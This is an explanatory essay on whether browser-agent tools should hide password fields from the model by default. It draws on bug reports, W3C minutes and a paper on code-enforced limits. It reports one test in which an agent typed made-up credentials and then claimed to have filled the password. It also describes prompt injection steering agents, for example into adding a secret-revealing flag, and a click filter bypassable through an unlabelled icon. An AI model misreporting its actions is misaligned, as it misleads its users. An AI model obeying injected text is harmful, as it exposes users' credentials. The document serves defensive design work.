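Cypress redacts credentials in its network logs by default, which counts against the claim that testing tools cannot hide credentials by default. The parallel is not exact, because Cypress edits only these logs, after the browser has used the real values, whereas an agent needs the snapshot to choose its next step. But Playwright could similarly let test assertions read the real field while giving the model a masked copy.

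### Recognising a secret

The problem of how software can recognise a secret predates browser agents. In *Mask Passwords in Fiddler Traces*, Spiess (2014) asked for a way to hide passwords in Fiddler, a program that records web traffic. Spiess had to mask them by hand before sending recordings to partners. Fiddler's author, posting as EricLaw, asked how Fiddler could identify a string as a password. Spiess suggested searching for strings from a list, which is essentially how secret substitution works today.

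A browser tool has more information than a traffic recorder because it can read a field's type. That information can be lost when one layer of software passes text to another. In *password visible in html output*, karlfock (2023) complained that Nightwatch, a testing framework, printed passwords in its HTML, JSON and XML reports even when a test used `setPassword`. A contributor explained that Nightwatch controls browsers through Selenium, whose interface has no way to mark typed text as secret. That limitation doesn't explain Playwright MCP's snapshots, because the 2024 code copied each value directly from the field, where the type was also available.

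In another part of its library, Browser Use already guesses which values are secret. Version 1.0 runs the model's code in a separate process and passes on only an approved set of environment variables, excluding any whose name contains KEY, TOKEN, SECRET, PASSW, CREDENTIAL or AUTH. The company uses this rule even though it misses some secrets, including, as Browser Use acknowledges, passwords in proxy addresses. It could apply the same reasoning to password fields, which are easier to recognise than a badly named variable.

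Field types are still an imperfect guide, as one-time codes in plain text boxes and WebKit's obscured autofilled fields show. Masking the right field can also leave a copy of its value elsewhere in the page. According to UW-Madison, Rishabh Khandelwal, Asmit Nayak and Kassem Fawaz studied more than 7,000 websites and found that about 15% stored sensitive information as plain text in their HTML source. A snapshot from the accessibility tree would leave out much of that source, but a command that returns the page's HTML would include it.

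Anchor Browser, a browser service, has a masking feature that blurs password, email, phone and card fields, which it recognises by signs such as their type, name or autocomplete label. It also masks sensitive text elsewhere on the page. The feature is "disabled by default", and Anchor Browser recommends it for recordings and live views. An agent may need to read an email address to check which account it is using, so this feature would be harder to turn on for everyone than one that masks only passwords.

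In other cases, the protection may be unfinished. Users of the testing tool Katalon complained in *Recorder exposes password on login pages* that exported scripts contained passwords in plain text, and staff answered that Katalon did not support masking "yet".

### Gaps in images and scripts

Browser Use's documentation lists gaps for screenshots and scripts. These gaps limit what the company can promise, but a text filter still has some value. BrowserStack's bug recorder, for example, hides credential-like network values by default, although it cannot hide anything in screenshots.

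Developers can hide some sensitive fields in screenshots themselves. In *Agent screenshot timing issues*, theoephraim changed the screenshot function of Stagehand, Browserbase's library for browser agents, to paint over the fields on a list. This took only a few lines because the function already accepted areas to mask, but the developer had to know which fields to list.

A test in the same report, from January 2026, shows how a model can react when a filled field looks empty. theoephraim gave an agent two tools that filled in a username and a password without revealing either. After each tool ran, the model judged that the field was still empty, apparently because its screenshot was outdated. It concluded that the tools had failed and typed the made-up values "testuser" and "testpass". When the next screenshot showed dots, it reported that it had filled in the password, although the real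 password was "test123".

The logged run had no masking, so masking did not cause the error. But a filter that shows a filled field as empty would give the model the same false information. The tools also returned no confirmation that they had worked. A developer could add one to any command that types a hidden value.

Another risk is that people will trust a partial filter too much. An older Playwright MCP configuration file describes the secrets option as a way to "prevent LLM from getting sensitive data", though it describes saved login state as more secure. Microsoft's current warning is more cautious.

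Experience supports the concern about misplaced trust. Developers who had listed their secrets could reasonably have believed the secrets were safe before Microsoft fixed the console logs and Aikido (2025) reported that browser-use's history was unfiltered. But a maker can attach the same warning to a filter that is on by default, so the risk of misplaced trust doesn't by itself explain why the filter is off.

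### Existing users and the developer's responsibility

agent-browser's developers keep protections optional so that existing workflows continue to work. This is a real cost, since a script that reads a field's value from the output would break if the tool began to hide it. But makers accept such costs when they want a change enough, as Microsoft did with Playwright MCP's default snapshots and Browser Use did with its old secret tags.

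Several framework makers, including Microsoft and Browser Use, leave isolation to whoever builds the agent. This makes sense when the threat is a deliberate attacker, because a framework's maker doesn't know which sites an agent will visit, whose accounts it will use or what else runs on the computer.

Leaving filtering to the developer is a weaker answer to accidental leaks, because the developer may no longer have the information needed to prevent them. In the 2024 code, Playwright's snapshot describes a field with a role, a name and a value, such as "textbox: hello world", and omits the input's type. A client receiving this text can search for the word "password" in the field's name, but the field could be named "PIN" or "Passwort", or have no name. Playwright's own script can read the type before it writes the field's line in the snapshot.

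Google's defaults seem to depend more on the intended user than on technical difficulty. Gemini in Chrome withholds passwords and has no switch to expose them. Chrome DevTools MCP, which gives outside models access to the same browser, can redact sensitive network headers, but this option is off by default as of November 2026, according to Chrome for Developers. Its tools for running JavaScript are on by default. Someone debugging a failed login may need to inspect the header that caused it, while someone asking Gemini about an invoice doesn't need to see headers. This difference could explain both choices, though Google doesn't give it as the reason.

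Companies also offer stronger protection as a separate service. In *Secure credentials for AI agents*, Browserbase promises that credentials do not reach the model or Browserbase's logs when developers use 1Password's login service.

### Whether an agent should see less than its user

With a default mask, someone other than the user decides what the agent may read. Participants in a W3C meeting on 12 November 2025 disagreed about who that should be. The draft minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (W3C, 2025), record a discussion of whether websites should mark sensitive content for agents.

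One participant, tomayac, argued that an agent might have to ignore such marks to do its job. For example, an agent that helps a disabled person use a website may need to read what the site has labelled "sensitive data". Another participant, alanbuxey7, expected users to be frustrated if they could see something on the page that their agent could not.

Sites could also misuse the marks. AramZS predicted that many website owners would use redaction in unintended ways, since publishers who don't want AI systems to read their articles could label everything as sensitive. Agents would then ignore the labels. dveditz imagined a shop that marks its real price as unsafe and gives agents a button to buy at a higher price.

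mnot defended the marks on the grounds that attackers need them less than defenders do. An attacker has to find only one piece of sensitive content and can do so without help, whereas a defender has to protect all of it. vasilii wanted to go further and have the browser remove marked content before the agent could read it.

Most of these objections concern marks that only the agent obeys. A password field is different because the browser also hides its contents from the user. If a shop put its price in a password field to hide it from agents, its customers would see only dots too. In the meeting, AramZS similarly distinguished redacting content from marking a field as sensitive, and objected mainly to redaction. The same problem arises when the user clicks "Show password", because Chrome's rule then hides text from Gemini that the user can read.

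Accessibility is the best argument for allowing an opt-out from masking. A blind user might ask an agent to check a password for typos, which the agent couldn't do if masking were always on. However, the W3C participants were discussing possible standards, and none of their recorded remarks explains why any existing tool has the default it does.

### Limits enforced in code

*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) draws on the experience of running a commercial agent made by FillApp, the company Vardanyan founded. Vardanyan argues that the model should not make security decisions, because text on a page can manipulate it through prompt injection. Even a defence that fails 1% of the time is too weak for an agent with access to email and bank accounts. Asking the user to approve every action does not solve this either, because people start approving without reading.

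Ordinary code should therefore set the limits. In Vardanyan's design, the software restricts the agent to a short list of sites and blocks clicks on elements whose labels contain words such as "refund", "delete", "transfer" or "password" unless the user confirms. Each agent has a narrow job, and an agent that only summarises pages has no command for clicking or typing.

Snapshot filtering deletes whole regions of a page from the snapshot before the model receives it. For example, if a recruiting agent needs LinkedIn profiles but not private messages, the software deletes the message areas. Filtering could therefore hide a one-time code in an inbox, which a mask for password fields would miss. However, someone has to write the rule for each site and update it when the site changes.

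Vardanyan overstates the result by calling it a guarantee that even a manipulated model cannot leak the messages. The agent in the paper can also take screenshots, and the messages could appear in them unless the software masks them there too. The keyword rule is similarly limited, since it would stop a click on "Show password" but not on an unlabelled eye icon that does the same thing.

The paper reports no test of the filter or the keyword rule. Its main result, 45 of 53 challenges completed on the WebGames benchmark, measures the agent's capability rather than its safety. The argument for relying on code rather than the model's judgement is still persuasive for password fields, because code can check whether an input has the type "password" without interpreting the page.

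Vardanyan's agent also edits snapshots to save money. A smaller model selects the relevant parts of the page, reducing the main model's input per step from about 10,000 tokens to between 500 and 1,000. In one long task, this lowered the total cost by 57%, even though the agent made 34% more tool calls, partly to retrieve content the smaller model had left out. An agent can evidently work with heavily edited snapshots.

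But trimming snapshots to reduce cost is a poor substitute for a password filter. The smaller model is instructed to keep every form and interactive element, so it would keep the password field. It also receives the full snapshot before anything is trimmed, so if Dana's password were in that snapshot, this step would expose it to an additional model.

### The case for masking password inputs by default

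A narrow default would avoid many of these difficulties. The software would mask any field that is or was a password input, show the model that the field is filled, and let the developer turn the mask off.

The best argument for masking by default is that mistakes are easier to notice. A developer who needs a real value but receives a marker sees the task fail and can look for the setting. When masking is off and a developer doesn't know they need it, the login still works, so nobody notices that the password has gone to the model's provider and perhaps into a log. Developers who never think about the setting are also unlikely to have listed their secrets.

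Snapshot filtering should add little time and cause few failed logins. Sentry Replay, which records visits to a website so that its developers can find faults, goes further than common agent frameworks by masking all text by default, though developers can unmask parts of it. In the GitHub issue *Replay*, bruno-garcia (2024) proposed making password fields impossible to unmask, and GitHub lists the issue as fixed by a code change.

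One argument for leaving the mask off by default is that it would prevent fewer leaks than people might expect. It does nothing when the model types the password itself, as in Microsoft's own login example. It helps when someone else has filled in the field, as Dana did, or when the browser has filled it in from saved logins. Nobody has measured how often agents encounter such pages, and many of the passwords in tests are made up anyway.

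The mask could do harm if it made developers careless. Someone who sees a marker in the snapshot might start using real accounts without turning off screenshots or restricting scripts. A clear warning would reduce this risk but not remove it. However, developers who already use real accounts would gain some protection without doing anything. For password inputs, the objections seem to be more about how to design and describe the mask than about whether to turn it on.

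One design question is who can turn the filter off. For Browse's proposed `--show-secrets` flag, fredluz wanted to require explicit consent. That consent is essential in a command-line tool because the model writes the commands, and injected text could otherwise cause it to add the flag.
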